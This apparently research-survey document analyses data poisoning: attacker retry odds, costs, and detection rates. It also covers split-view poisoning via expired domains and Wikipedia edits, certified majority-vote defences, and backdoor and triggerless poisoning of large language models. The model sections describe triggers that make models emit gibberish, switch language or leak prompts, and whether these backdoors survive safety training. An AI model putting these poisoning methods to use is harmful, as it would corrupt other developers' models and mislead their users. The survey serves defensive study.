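$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-P)^2\big] = (1-p)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(P).$$

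The more targets differ, the more the simple formula overstates the attacker's chances. In the earlier example, where half of all targets are immune and attempts on the others succeed 10 per cent of the time, the chance of total failure after 59 attempts on one target is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.9^{59} \approx 0.501.$$

The gap between the formula and the attacker's real chance of success grows with the number of attempts.

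| Attempts | Simple formula | One randomly chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 59 | 95% | 50% |

Each failure also makes it more likely that the target is immune. The first attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success. After ten failures, the next attempt has a 2.6 per cent chance, and after 20 failures, 1.1 per cent. An attacker who can tell that an attempt has failed and is free to choose another target should therefore do so.

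Published results allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. In the configuration where gradient matching averaged 32.5 per cent, the standard error across the ten targets was 12.27 points. After subtracting the variation that chance would produce with eight runs per target, the variance between targets is about 0.14. With this variance, the equation for two attempts gives a 40 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 54 per cent if the attempts were independent. If the first attempt fails, the second has about a 12 per cent chance of success instead of 32.5 per cent.

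Ten targets are too few for a precise estimate, and other configurations varied much less. But the calculation applies to the most convenient retry, where the same poisons stay in the data and the victim retrains with new seeds. In this example, a second training run helps the attacker far less than you would expect from the average.

Like the target, the victim's architecture, filters and training settings may stay the same from one attempt to the next. Each can raise or lower the success rate of every attempt on that victim, so $P$ should vary with all of them.

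### The victim's settings against luck in training

Sun and colleagues compared the effects of a training setting and a training seed in the same experiment. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data with poisoned examples for one of three tasks: writing a short verse, writing a long narrative, or producing a turn in a conversation. The poisoned examples contained a planted name, a planted sentence with a name in it, or any of several planted names from one category. The attacker wanted the model to include this content whenever it performed the poisoned task, without needing a trigger.

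The attack success rate is the share of one model's responses to the poisoned task that contain the planted content. Sun and colleagues sampled 90 responses from each model and counted the attack as successful if at least 60 per cent contained the content. For the retry argument, one attempt is one trained model, so the relevant rate is the share of models that reached this threshold.

They trained 72 models, using every combination of three tasks, three types of content, two poison budgets (50 and 100 examples), two training seeds and two learning rates. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training update, and the higher rate was twice the lower one. These are the numbers of successful attacks, out of nine models in each cell:

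| | 50 poisons, first seed | 100 poisons, first seed | 50 poisons, second seed | 100 poisons, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher learning rate | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

At the lower learning rate, none of Sun and colleagues' 36 attacks succeeded with either seed. At the higher rate, 16 of 36 succeeded, eight with each seed. Doubling the budget from 50 to 100 poisons also made little difference, raising the number of successes from seven to nine. Sun and colleagues could not verify that the seeds matched in half of the pairs of models that should differ only in learning rate, but mismatched seeds could hardly explain the difference between 0 and 16 successes.

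The 60 per cent threshold makes the contrast look somewhat sharper than it was. In a set of nine models trained at the lower rate with 100 poisons, four never produced the planted content in 90 responses, but one produced it in 27.8 per cent of them. That attack counts as a failure, although a model that inserted the attacker's sentence into more than a quarter of its responses could still do harm.

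The equal totals for the two seeds are also weak evidence of how much a seed matters. The totals would have been similar even if luck alone had decided each run at the higher rate, with the same odds for both seeds. Measuring a seed's effect requires comparing the same attack under different seeds.

Sun and colleagues compared two seeds in a related test of 18 attacks, where they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They scored each model by how many of its responses contained the most common new word or phrase. The score typically changed by 3.9 percentage points when they retrained with the second seed, about as much as the 3.3 points it changed when they sampled new responses from the same model.

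Seeds had a larger effect in another of their tests, which used eight attacks on the long-narrative task. They shortened the poisoned responses while keeping all the planted content, and trained models on both versions with three seeds. The shorter responses worked better in seven of the eight attacks with one seed and in all eight with another. With the third seed, they worked better in four attacks and worse in the other four. An attacker who tested only that seed might have concluded that shortening the responses didn't help.

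The seed mattered much more for Huang and colleagues' bird, where the same poisons succeeded in about half of 300 runs. The size of the poison budget helps explain why. In a separate test on the same bird, they trained 72 networks at each of three budgets. Without poisons, the networks labelled the bird correctly. With a budget of 0.5 per cent, the results were mixed, and with 5 per cent, nearly all the networks labelled it a dog. The training seed seems to matter most when the poisons bring the model close to the boundary between success and failure. A new seed rarely changes the result when the attack is much weaker or stronger than that.

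A change in learning rate doesn't always stop an attack either. Huang and colleagues crafted MetaPoison's poisons for one learning rate and batch size (the number of images in each update), then, for each of ten birds, trained 30 victims with different settings. Large changes to either reduced the success rate, but not drastically. These were small image classifiers trained from scratch, whereas Sun and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained language model. A low learning rate may matter more in fine-tuning because it keeps the model closer to its original weights.

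The length of training also affects the success rate. With a pixel limit of 16, He and colleagues measured 72.9 per cent for gradient matching, while Geiping and colleagues had reported 90 per cent. He and colleagues attribute the difference to training for 160 epochs instead of 40. When they halved the pixel limit to 8 and kept the longer training, the rate fell to 35.4 per cent. Both factors therefore probably contributed to the gap between the benchmark and later results, the pixel limit more than the length of training.

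A developer who retrains every month will probably keep most settings the same, and the attacker can't change them. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends on whether they retry on one victim or on many. Across both learning rates, 16 of Sun and colleagues' 72 attacks succeeded, or 22 per cent, and at that rate the simple formula gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. If half of all developers used the lower learning rate and half the higher one, with the same results as in the experiment, an attacker who tried once on each of 12 randomly chosen developers would have roughly that 95 per cent chance, provided the attacks were otherwise independent. An attacker who made all 12 attempts on a single randomly chosen developer would succeed at most half the time, because no number of new seeds would help against a developer who used the lower rate.

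## What each attempt costs, whether the attacker learns the result, and what defences change

An attacker who needs 12 or 59 attempts has to pay for each one and avoid discovery throughout. The attacker also needs to know when an attempt has worked, which can be hard when the model belongs to someone else.

### The price of a first success

Let $c$ be the cost of one attempt and $p$ its chance of success. If attempts are independent and the attacker stops at the first success, they need $1/p$ attempts on average, so the expected cost of a first success is

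$$\frac{c}{p}.$$

At 500 dollars per attempt and a success rate of 2 per cent, an attacker would spend an average of 25,000 dollars to succeed once. About 13 per cent of attackers would still have no success after spending 50,000 dollars.

Discovery may end the campaign first. Let $d$ be the chance that someone detects a failed attempt, and suppose that detection stops the attacker for good. After an undetected failure, the attacker is back where they started, so the chance $S$ of succeeding before detection satisfies $S = p + (1-p)(1-d)S$. Solving for $S$ gives

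$$S = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}.$$

With a success rate $p$ of 2 per cent and a detection rate $d$ of 5 per cent, the attacker has a 29 per cent chance of succeeding before detection. If the detection rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 95 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on the ratio of $p$ to $d$. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts would also have a 95 per cent chance if the detection rate were 0.005 per cent, although it would take far longer.

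The formula assumes that every attempt has the same $p$ and $d$, that the attacker can go on indefinitely, and that nobody detects a successful attempt before the attacker benefits from it. The first is the most doubtful. If the target is immune, $S$ is zero however low $d$ is. The last matters less, because if detection could also stop successful attempts, the 29 per cent would fall only to 28.

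Getting caught may also carry a penalty. If a success is worth $V$ and detection costs the attacker $L$, the campaign makes a profit on average only when

$$pV > c + (1-p)\,d\,L.$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that getting the bag through is worth 1,000,000 dollars to the smuggler, and each attempt costs 10,000 dollars and works 2 per cent of the time. At a detection rate of 5 per cent, the campaign stops being worthwhile if getting caught would cost the smuggler more than about 204,000 dollars. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the limit is about 10 million dollars. Attackers with little to lose, such as anonymous vandals abroad, can mostly ignore the risk of getting caught.

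### Buying a share of a public dataset

The cost of an attempt includes access to the training data, which is very cheap for some public datasets. Some of these datasets are just lists of web addresses and captions, and website owners only lease their domain names. When a lease lapses, anyone can buy the name and decide what later visitors receive. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of attack split-view poisoning because the dataset's maintainer and its later users see different pictures at the same address.

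The figures below show how much of each dataset an attacker could have controlled by buying 1,000 dollars' worth of domains that had expired in 2022. All are lower bounds, and each count is the share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Share for $1,000 | Number of images | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.01% | 232,000 | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 0.10% | 747,000 | 5 |
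| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.05% | 204,000 | 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.61% | 600 | 7 |

Older datasets contain more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because its developers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some domains had expired during that time.

The 60-dollar estimate mentioned earlier covers a year's control of 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, far more than the 1,000 used in the simulated attack. However, the attacker can't change the captions, so only images with suitable captions are useful. For the simulation, Carlini and colleagues chose images from domains that would have cost up to 1,000 dollars in total. At the attack's 60 per cent success rate, the expected data cost of a first success was at most about 1,700 dollars. This figure is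 rough because the 60 per cent seems to mean six of ten targets on a single trained model.

One payment of 60 dollars covers everyone who downloads LAION-400M that year. The dataset is downloaded at least ten times a month, so the attack costs at most about 50 cents per download. If the attacker doesn't mind whose model fails, each download counts as a separate attempt.

The chance of detection also seems low. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset and monitored them for a year, sending an error message in place of each picture. Each domain's home page explained the research and gave an address where previous owners could ask for the domain back, but nobody wrote. This is only indirect evidence about $d$, because they never sent out a poisoned picture for anyone to notice.

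Wikipedia is harder to poison because volunteers revert most vandalism quickly. But the copies used for training record each article at a fairly predictable moment, so a malicious edit can end up in the copy even if someone reverts it soon afterwards. By a cautious estimate, an attacker could get edits into 6.5 per cent of the articles in the English copy. Of the 35 other language editions that Carlini and colleagues examined, 22 were more exposed than the English one.

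The 6.5 per cent is a share of articles, so someone who edited 100 articles could expect six or seven of the edits to make it into the copy. Wikipedia would probably block the editor first, so Carlini and colleagues doubt that an attacker could reach 6.5 per cent. Placing more poison raises $p$, but can also raise $d$.

The way poisons get into the data also affects how well laboratory success rates apply to real attacks. Xu and colleagues note that most targeted attacks replace clean training images with poisoned versions, which is notably easier than adding poisoned images to an intact training set. The buyer of an expired domain can replace images, but someone who uploads new images and waits for a scraper can only add them.

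### Computing time

Crafting poisons for small image classifiers takes little computing time. The gradient matching experiments by Xu and colleagues took up to 1 hour 40 minutes each on CIFAR-10 and up to 3 hours 10 minutes on TinyImageNet. In transfer learning, one attempt with feature collision or Bullseye Polytope took between 40 and 100 seconds. Xu and colleagues left out convex polytope because it took more than an hour.

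If a graphics processor costs two dollars an hour to rent, an attempt of 1 hour 40 minutes costs about 3.30 dollars. At a success rate of 1 per cent, an attacker would spend about 330 dollars on computing, on average, to get a first success.

Testing poisons on a surrogate of a large model costs far more. For their simulated attack, Carlini and colleagues trained a model on about 400 million images with 16 high-end processors. Few attackers could repeat that dozens of times to find the best set of poisons, so for most, $p$ will be lower against large models than it would be with unlimited testing.

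### Training runs the attacker cannot see

However much money attackers have, they must wait for the developer to train a new model before they can try again. At a success rate of 5 per cent, an attacker needs 14 attempts for a better than even chance of success. If the developer trains a new model every three months, 14 attempts take three and a half years. During that time the developer may change the architecture, the data sources or the filters, and the old poisons may stop working.

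Each attempt also involves delays of unknown length. Some downloads that Carlini and colleagues recorded took a few hours and others took several weeks, and the attacker has to keep control of the pictures until the download finishes. The developer may then take months to train, test and release the model.

Even after the model is released, the attacker may not know why an attack failed. Large developers of language models typically don't disclose their training datasets, as He and colleagues point out in their position paper. If the model behaves normally, the attacker can't tell whether the poisons failed by chance in that training run and are worth trying again, or whether a filter or later training will defeat them every time.

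The expected cost $c/p$ applies only to attackers who can see their results, because it assumes that they stop at the first success. An attacker who can't see the results has to choose the number of attempts in advance. At a success rate of 5 per cent, 59 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success and cost $59c$, while an attacker who can stop at the first success spends $20c$ on average. An attacker who can't see the results also doesn't know when a target is probably immune and it would be better to move on to another.

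How much an attacker needs to know the result depends on the attacker's goal. If the poisoned filter blocks the competitor's emails, the retailer benefits even without knowing it. The smuggler has to know whether the attack worked before sending the bag, but the obvious test is to send a bag, which could lead to an arrest. The retailer can test the filter much more safely by opening an account with the same email provider and sending it messages like the competitor's.

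Retrying is much easier when the victim fine-tunes often on data from users. If a spam filter retrained every night, the retailer would get 14 attempts in two weeks and could check the result each morning. But if the filter drops old emails from its training data, a success may last only a day.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can download the model and test the target in private as often as they like, which removes much of the uncertainty about whether the attack worked. The attacker can also use the weights to compute Xu and colleagues' poisoning distance, which needs no training data and could help them choose among targets. If other developers fine-tune the same model, the attacker also has an accurate surrogate for each developer's starting point. However, publishing the weights does not make the original developer train more often.

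### Filters, alarms and hash checks

Some defences lower $p$, some raise $d$, and a few do both. Data augmentation only lowers $p$, and attackers who prepare for it undo most of that reduction. A filter can lower $p$ or raise $d$, depending on what the developer does with the examples it catches.

Suppose an attack works 2 per cent of the time and the developer detects 0.1 per cent of failures, which gives the attacker a 95 per cent chance of eventual success. The developer then installs a filter that removes nine in ten poisoned batches. If the filter deletes them and nobody investigates, the success rate per attempt falls to 0.2 per cent and the chance of eventual success falls to 67 per cent. If someone examines each batch the filter catches, traces it and blocks the attacker for good, the chance of eventual success falls to 0.2 per cent.

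That is the best case for the defender. On the open web, an attacker can often return under another name, and a filter that raises many false alarms would leave the staff no time to trace anyone. Still, the same filter gives much more protection to a developer who investigates suspicious data than to one who only deletes it.

Hash checks almost completely prevent poisoning through expired domains. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file gives a different code. If the maintainer publishes the hash of every original picture, users can discard any download that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues recommended this to the maintainers of the ten datasets they studied. Six, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, now come with hashes, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to the most popular download program.

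Users still have to turn the option on. FaceScrub and another older dataset of faces already had hashes, but nearly all the programs for downloading these datasets did not check the hashes. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, came without hashes.

Checking hashes also removes a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the original CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing them. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft poisons that pass it.

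The harmless mismatches also help the attacker stay hidden. A thousand poisoned pictures among 1.8 million changed ones are unlikely to attract attention, so the hash check hardly raises $d$, although it lowers $p$ to almost zero for this route. The check also can't help if the picture was already poisoned when the maintainer first collected it.

Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect 89.5 per cent of them from a malicious edit made at a random time. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. They estimate that volunteers revert 50 per cent of malicious edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism in the copies to a fifth. Neither measure would stop edits that look correct to a human reader.

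For data from the open web, where nobody holds a trusted original, they suggest accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would mainly raise $c$, because the attacker would have to control many sites instead of one.

### Defence by majority vote

Developers can rarely be sure how much these defences lower $p$ against an attacker who knows about them. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that such attackers have often defeated defences that lack a formal guarantee. A certified defence has a proof that no attack below a stated size can change the model's answer for a given input. Below that size $p$ is zero, so retrying doesn't help.

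*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the standard method. A fixed rule assigns every training example to one of $k$ groups based only on the example's content. For images, the rule uses the sum of the pixel values. The developer trains a separate network on each group, and the networks vote on each new input. Since an example belongs to only one group, adding or removing it can change at most one vote.

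Let $n_y$ be the number of votes for class $y$, and let $c^*$ be the winning class. The label stays the same for any attack that adds or removes at most

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_{c^*} - \max_{y \neq c^*}\big(n_y + \mathbf{1}[y \text{ wins ties}]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

training examples, where the term in square brackets is 1 if class $y$ would beat $c^*$ in a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose nine networks vote on the smuggler's bag. Seven label it a weapon and two label it a bicycle. The lead is five votes, so $\rho$ is 2. If an attacker switches two votes from "weapon" to "bicycle", "weapon" still wins five to four. Switching three gives "bicycle" a majority.

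Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because the new version may belong to a different group from the old one. The certificate of 2 therefore covers two added images but only one altered image. It applies to all the poisons in the training set together, so if the attacker adds one image before each retraining and nobody removes any, the third attempt exceeds it.

The guarantee costs accuracy, because each network sees only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi report these results for CIFAR-10:

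| Networks | Images per network | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |

The median certificate is the largest attack size at which the vote is still correct and certified for half of the test images. A vote of 1,000 networks has no median certificate, because it labels fewer than half of the images correctly even without an attack. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on all the data labels about 95 per cent of test images correctly. But Levine and Feizi used a different network design, so splitting the data may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

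Nine changes correspond to four altered images, while most CIFAR-10 experiments let the attacker alter 500. The method therefore gives up a lot of accuracy on this dataset to rule out only attacks much smaller than those researchers usually study. It does better on easier tasks. For handwritten digits, 1,200 networks had a median certificate of 448 and were 96 per cent accurate. For German traffic signs, 50 networks had a certificate of 20 and were 89 per cent accurate.

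Voting works worst where training data are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies models that learn from networks of linked items with few labels and links. When an attacker could poison both, voting could use only about ten groups in practice, and it gave hardly any usable guarantee against even one poisoned label or link.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificate also covers backdoor attacks whose trigger works only if the attacker has poisoned the training data. But the median certificate is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can choose the target, because half of the images have a weaker certificate or none. The defender can see how close each vote is and have a person check the close ones.

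Researchers in this area still pursue guarantees against poisoning despite low measured success rates. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) accepts Schwarzschild and colleagues' finding that success depends heavily on the test setup, but argues that the threat remains because attacks still work in many settings and attackers may develop stronger ones. Its proposed method gives larger certificates by using each example to train several networks, assigned in a fixed pattern.

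### Certificates since 2025

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is right, partition and vote comes within a constant factor of that limit when it uses the learning method that needs the least data. Large improvements would then have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples or from narrower assumptions about the attacker, and researchers have tried both in work from 2026.

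Levine and Feizi's proof assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a network's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many wrong labels each network can withstand. Suppose the three easiest to switch to "bicycle", of the seven networks that label the bag a weapon, need four, five and six wrong labels. The attacker then needs 15 wrong labels to change the result, and the certificate rises from 2 to 14.

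With this method, ten networks on CIFAR-10 withstood up to 26.5 per cent more wrong labels at the median than 1,000 networks did under the older proof. This undermines the assumption that strong guarantees require many networks. However, the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it covers only attacks that change labels, not clean-label poisons.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) offers a framework that fits clean-label attacks better. It starts from networks trained on random samples of the data. Suppose each network trains on 100 images drawn from 50,000, and the attacker has altered ten of the 50,000. About 98 per cent of the samples contain none of the altered images, so the attacker can change only about 2 per cent of the networks' votes.

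Rose and Oprea also add random noise to the sampled images, which makes small changes to the pixels hard to distinguish from the noise. They then bound how much the attacker can shift the distribution of noisy training sets. If $\nu$ is the distribution without poisons and $\nu'$ the distribution with them, the measure is

$$D_f(\nu' \,\|\, \nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{d\nu'}{d\nu}\right)\right],$$

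where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, so the measure is zero when the two distributions are the same. If it stays small enough, the winning label can't change. The certificate can therefore take into account both how many images the attacker altered and how much each one changed. Partition and vote ignores the size of the change, so to that method a barely visible alteration is as dangerous as a completely new picture.

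In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) apply partition and vote to language models. They distinguish a guarantee that the output won't change from a guarantee that the attacker can't produce one specific harmful output. The second matches the usual definition of success in targeted poisoning and can hold against more changed votes. In the luggage example, three changed votes were enough for "bicycle" to win, but the smuggler needs "safe" to win, which takes four.

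In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a small language model on each. The median certificate against a wrong but valid tool call was 249 examples, or about 0.5 per cent of the training data. The vote picked the correct tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning.

The certificate is much larger than the one for CIFAR-10, probably because a pretrained language model can learn a task from 100 examples. But the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained weights, so poison in the pretraining data could affect every vote.

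Running 500 models also raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds on a single processor. A developer with enough processors could restore the 0.3-second response by running the models in parallel. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent and the median certificate to 163.

Voting can also help against attacks too large for any certificate to cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 per cent of a dataset of human preferences and compared single models with votes among 20 models. The vote lowered the attack success rate in all 24 combinations of three language models, four topics the attacker wanted to promote and two settings for the randomness of the output. Where the single model was most vulnerable, the vote cut the rate from 48.9 to 5.73 per cent. An attacker who designed the poisons with the vote in mind might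 do better.

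## Success rates against large language models

Most of the low success rates in this debate come from attacks on small image classifiers. A large language model writes text instead of choosing a label, and many people can ask it similar questions every day. Researchers have poisoned language models very reliably with tiny amounts of data, but mostly with backdoor attacks rather than triggerless ones.

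### 250 documents

The best-known result comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reports the experiments with 250 documents that the AI Security Institute describes. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

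A poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the text before it. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

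The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but the attack never worked with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest one. One possible reason the largest models needed no more poison is that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the dilution.

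If one trial is one training run, the attack succeeded in 24 of 24 trials with 250 documents and in none of 24 with 100. With so few trials, a true success rate of 88 per cent could still produce 24 successes in a row, and a true rate of 12 per cent could produce 24 failures. But the difference between the two results is so large that the number of poisoned documents must matter far more than chance here. An attacker who can place 250 documents hardly needs to retry. Three batches of 100 would also be enough to pass that number, provided nobody removes the earlier ones.

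### How constant the number is

Producing gibberish is an unusually simple goal, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with 0.1 to 5 per cent of the data poisoned. The success rate was the share of triggered outputs that switched language. It depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the data. However, when poisoned examples made up a large part of each batch, the model needed to see more of them, perhaps because it has to learn the behaviour over several separate updates.

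Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They also used OpenAI's commercial service to fine-tune GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. With training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80 per cent somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

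For these GPT-3.5-turbo tests, they fitted the formula

$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the training set and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, a training set 100 times as large (100,000 examples instead of 1,000) requires only about five more poisons for the same success rate. It captures the trend better than the exact numbers. It puts the 80 per cent mark at 32 to 37 poisons, fewer than the tests needed, and Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the data.

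The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80 per cent success rate at the lowest learning rate, and 20 at a learning rate 16 times as high. This agrees with *Localize-and-Detect*, in which no attack succeeded at the lower of two learning rates.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) suggests that the number of poisons an attack needs is constant only within limits. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B to answer someone called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, the behaviour disappeared when the number of poisons fell from 500 to 400. With 500 poisons, adding clean examples weakened the attack once the average batch held less than one poison. But with 1,500 poisons, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42 and 62 per cent, even with 400,000 clean examples.

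The title refers to the finding that diluting the poison can also help the attacker. In a training set of fixed size, the attack success rate rose and then fell as the poisoned share grew. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison during pretraining changes with its size and as training progresses. So 250 documents may not be enough for every behaviour and every training run, but a bigger dataset won't necessarily make the model safe.

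### Why a trigger makes the attack easier

All the attacks by Souly and colleagues rely on a trigger that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so the clean data contain almost nothing that teaches the model to respond normally to it. A triggerless attack on a common question has to compete with every clean document on the subject, and a larger dataset will contain more of those. The finding that attacks need a near-constant number of poisoned documents may therefore not apply to triggerless attacks.

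Fendley and colleagues describe triggerless attacks as having an "identity trigger", a rule that leaves the input unchanged, so the attacker does not need to add anything to the input later.

An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), covered both kinds. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent, or 100 million, were poisoned. That is about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as in the 250 documents. They then post-trained the models with instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning) and preference learning.

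| Attack | Trigger | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | In models above 1 billion parameters, more text leaked than with a hand-written attack on clean models |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

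Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could put the gibberish trigger on its own web pages, so that chatbots fail when they try to use its articles. This attack would disrupt other people's conversations with the chatbots.

The last attack in the table is the closest to targeted poisoning as researchers define it for images. Zhang and colleagues used 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, such as whether HP or Epson makes more reliable printers and whether California is larger than Texas. They tested the models on questions that were not in the poisoned data. An attack succeeded if the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to one favouring the alternative. This test compares only two sentences, so it doesn't measure how often a user would read the false claim.

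Zhang and colleagues tried smaller budgets only for the attack that makes a model produce gibberish. It still clearly worked when they poisoned 0.001 per cent of the data, or a million tokens, but not when they poisoned 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues later found a similar threshold, between about 170,000 poisoned tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 (250 documents). The agreement is only approximate because the two studies used different documents and tests.

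### What later training removes

Post-training removed the backdoor for harmful requests but not the other three attacks, perhaps because safety training teaches a model to refuse such requests. Ordinary post-training does little to teach a model which printer to prefer or how to respond to a meaningless string. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation. Their models may have been too weak to learn to give coherent harmful answers, since the trigger still changed the models' behaviour and they often produced broken text. A more capable model might retain the backdoor.

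Souly and colleagues simulated safety training for their German backdoor by fine-tuning poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The attack's success rate fell to nearly zero for Pythia, and 100 such examples were enough to bring it below 30 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo. However, this defender knew which behaviour to train against, and a real defender usually wouldn't. A backdoor that still worked in a quarter of cases could also do a good deal of harm.

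Training on ordinary clean data weakened the backdoor more slowly. When all the poisoned samples came at the start of fine-tuning, a long stretch of clean data afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero. In pretraining, the backdoor faded gradually, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned samples had been mixed into the data. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training.

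They also cite earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models. Those researchers used a large amount of malicious data to fine-tune the backdoors into a finished model, which most outsiders could not do. Published results on whether post-training helps therefore conflict partly because they come from tests of different backdoors, planted at different stages.

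### Planted words in poems and stories

Triggerless attacks can work well in fine-tuning, where the training set is small. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each training set contained 1,000 ordinary examples and ten poisoned ones, which taught the model to mention a year, an animal, a place or a person's name whenever it did a particular writing task. In some attacks the model had to use one fixed word, and in others any word of the right kind counted. The success rate is the share of outputs on that task that contained a qualifying word.

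When the task was to write a poem from a title, attacks succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time on average across all models and settings. The most successful attack reached 91.5 per cent, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70 per cent in their most vulnerable setting. Larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable than smaller ones. The average attack would count as a failure under the 60 per cent threshold in *Localize-and-Detect*, although it put the attacker's word into more than a third of the poems.

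When any word of the right kind would do, the success rate depended heavily on the kind of word. With five mentions in each poisoned example, the attack succeeded 77.9 per cent of the time for years, 59.4 for places, 51.4 for animals and 12.7 for names. After seeing seven different years in the poisoned examples, the models used 39 on average, but with names they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. When the attacker wanted one fixed word, the rates were much closer together, from 50.4 per cent for names to 64.5 per cent for years.

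Longer answers were harder to poison. With one fixed word mentioned once per example, the success rate fell from 33.7 per cent for answers of 100 words to 26.0 per cent for 500 words and 11.4 per cent for 1,000 words. In a follow-up with one model, Sun and colleagues kept the length at 1,000 words and changed only where the planted year appeared in the poisoned examples, which raised the success rate from 13 to 46 per cent. Some of the low rates for long answers therefore reflect how the researchers wrote their poisons, and a different attacker might do better.

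The average success rate also varied by task, from 22.0 per cent for expanding a summary into a story to 12.3 per cent for writing a story around given facts. Poisoning seems to work best when the user's request leaves the model free to write almost anything.

Some of the measured success may also have causes other than the poison. Before fine-tuning, the models never used the planted words on unrelated tasks, but poems are more likely to contain some of them by chance. The fixed word for animals, for example, was "birds", which appears in many poems anyway. Chance matches probably inflate the success rates for years and personal names less.

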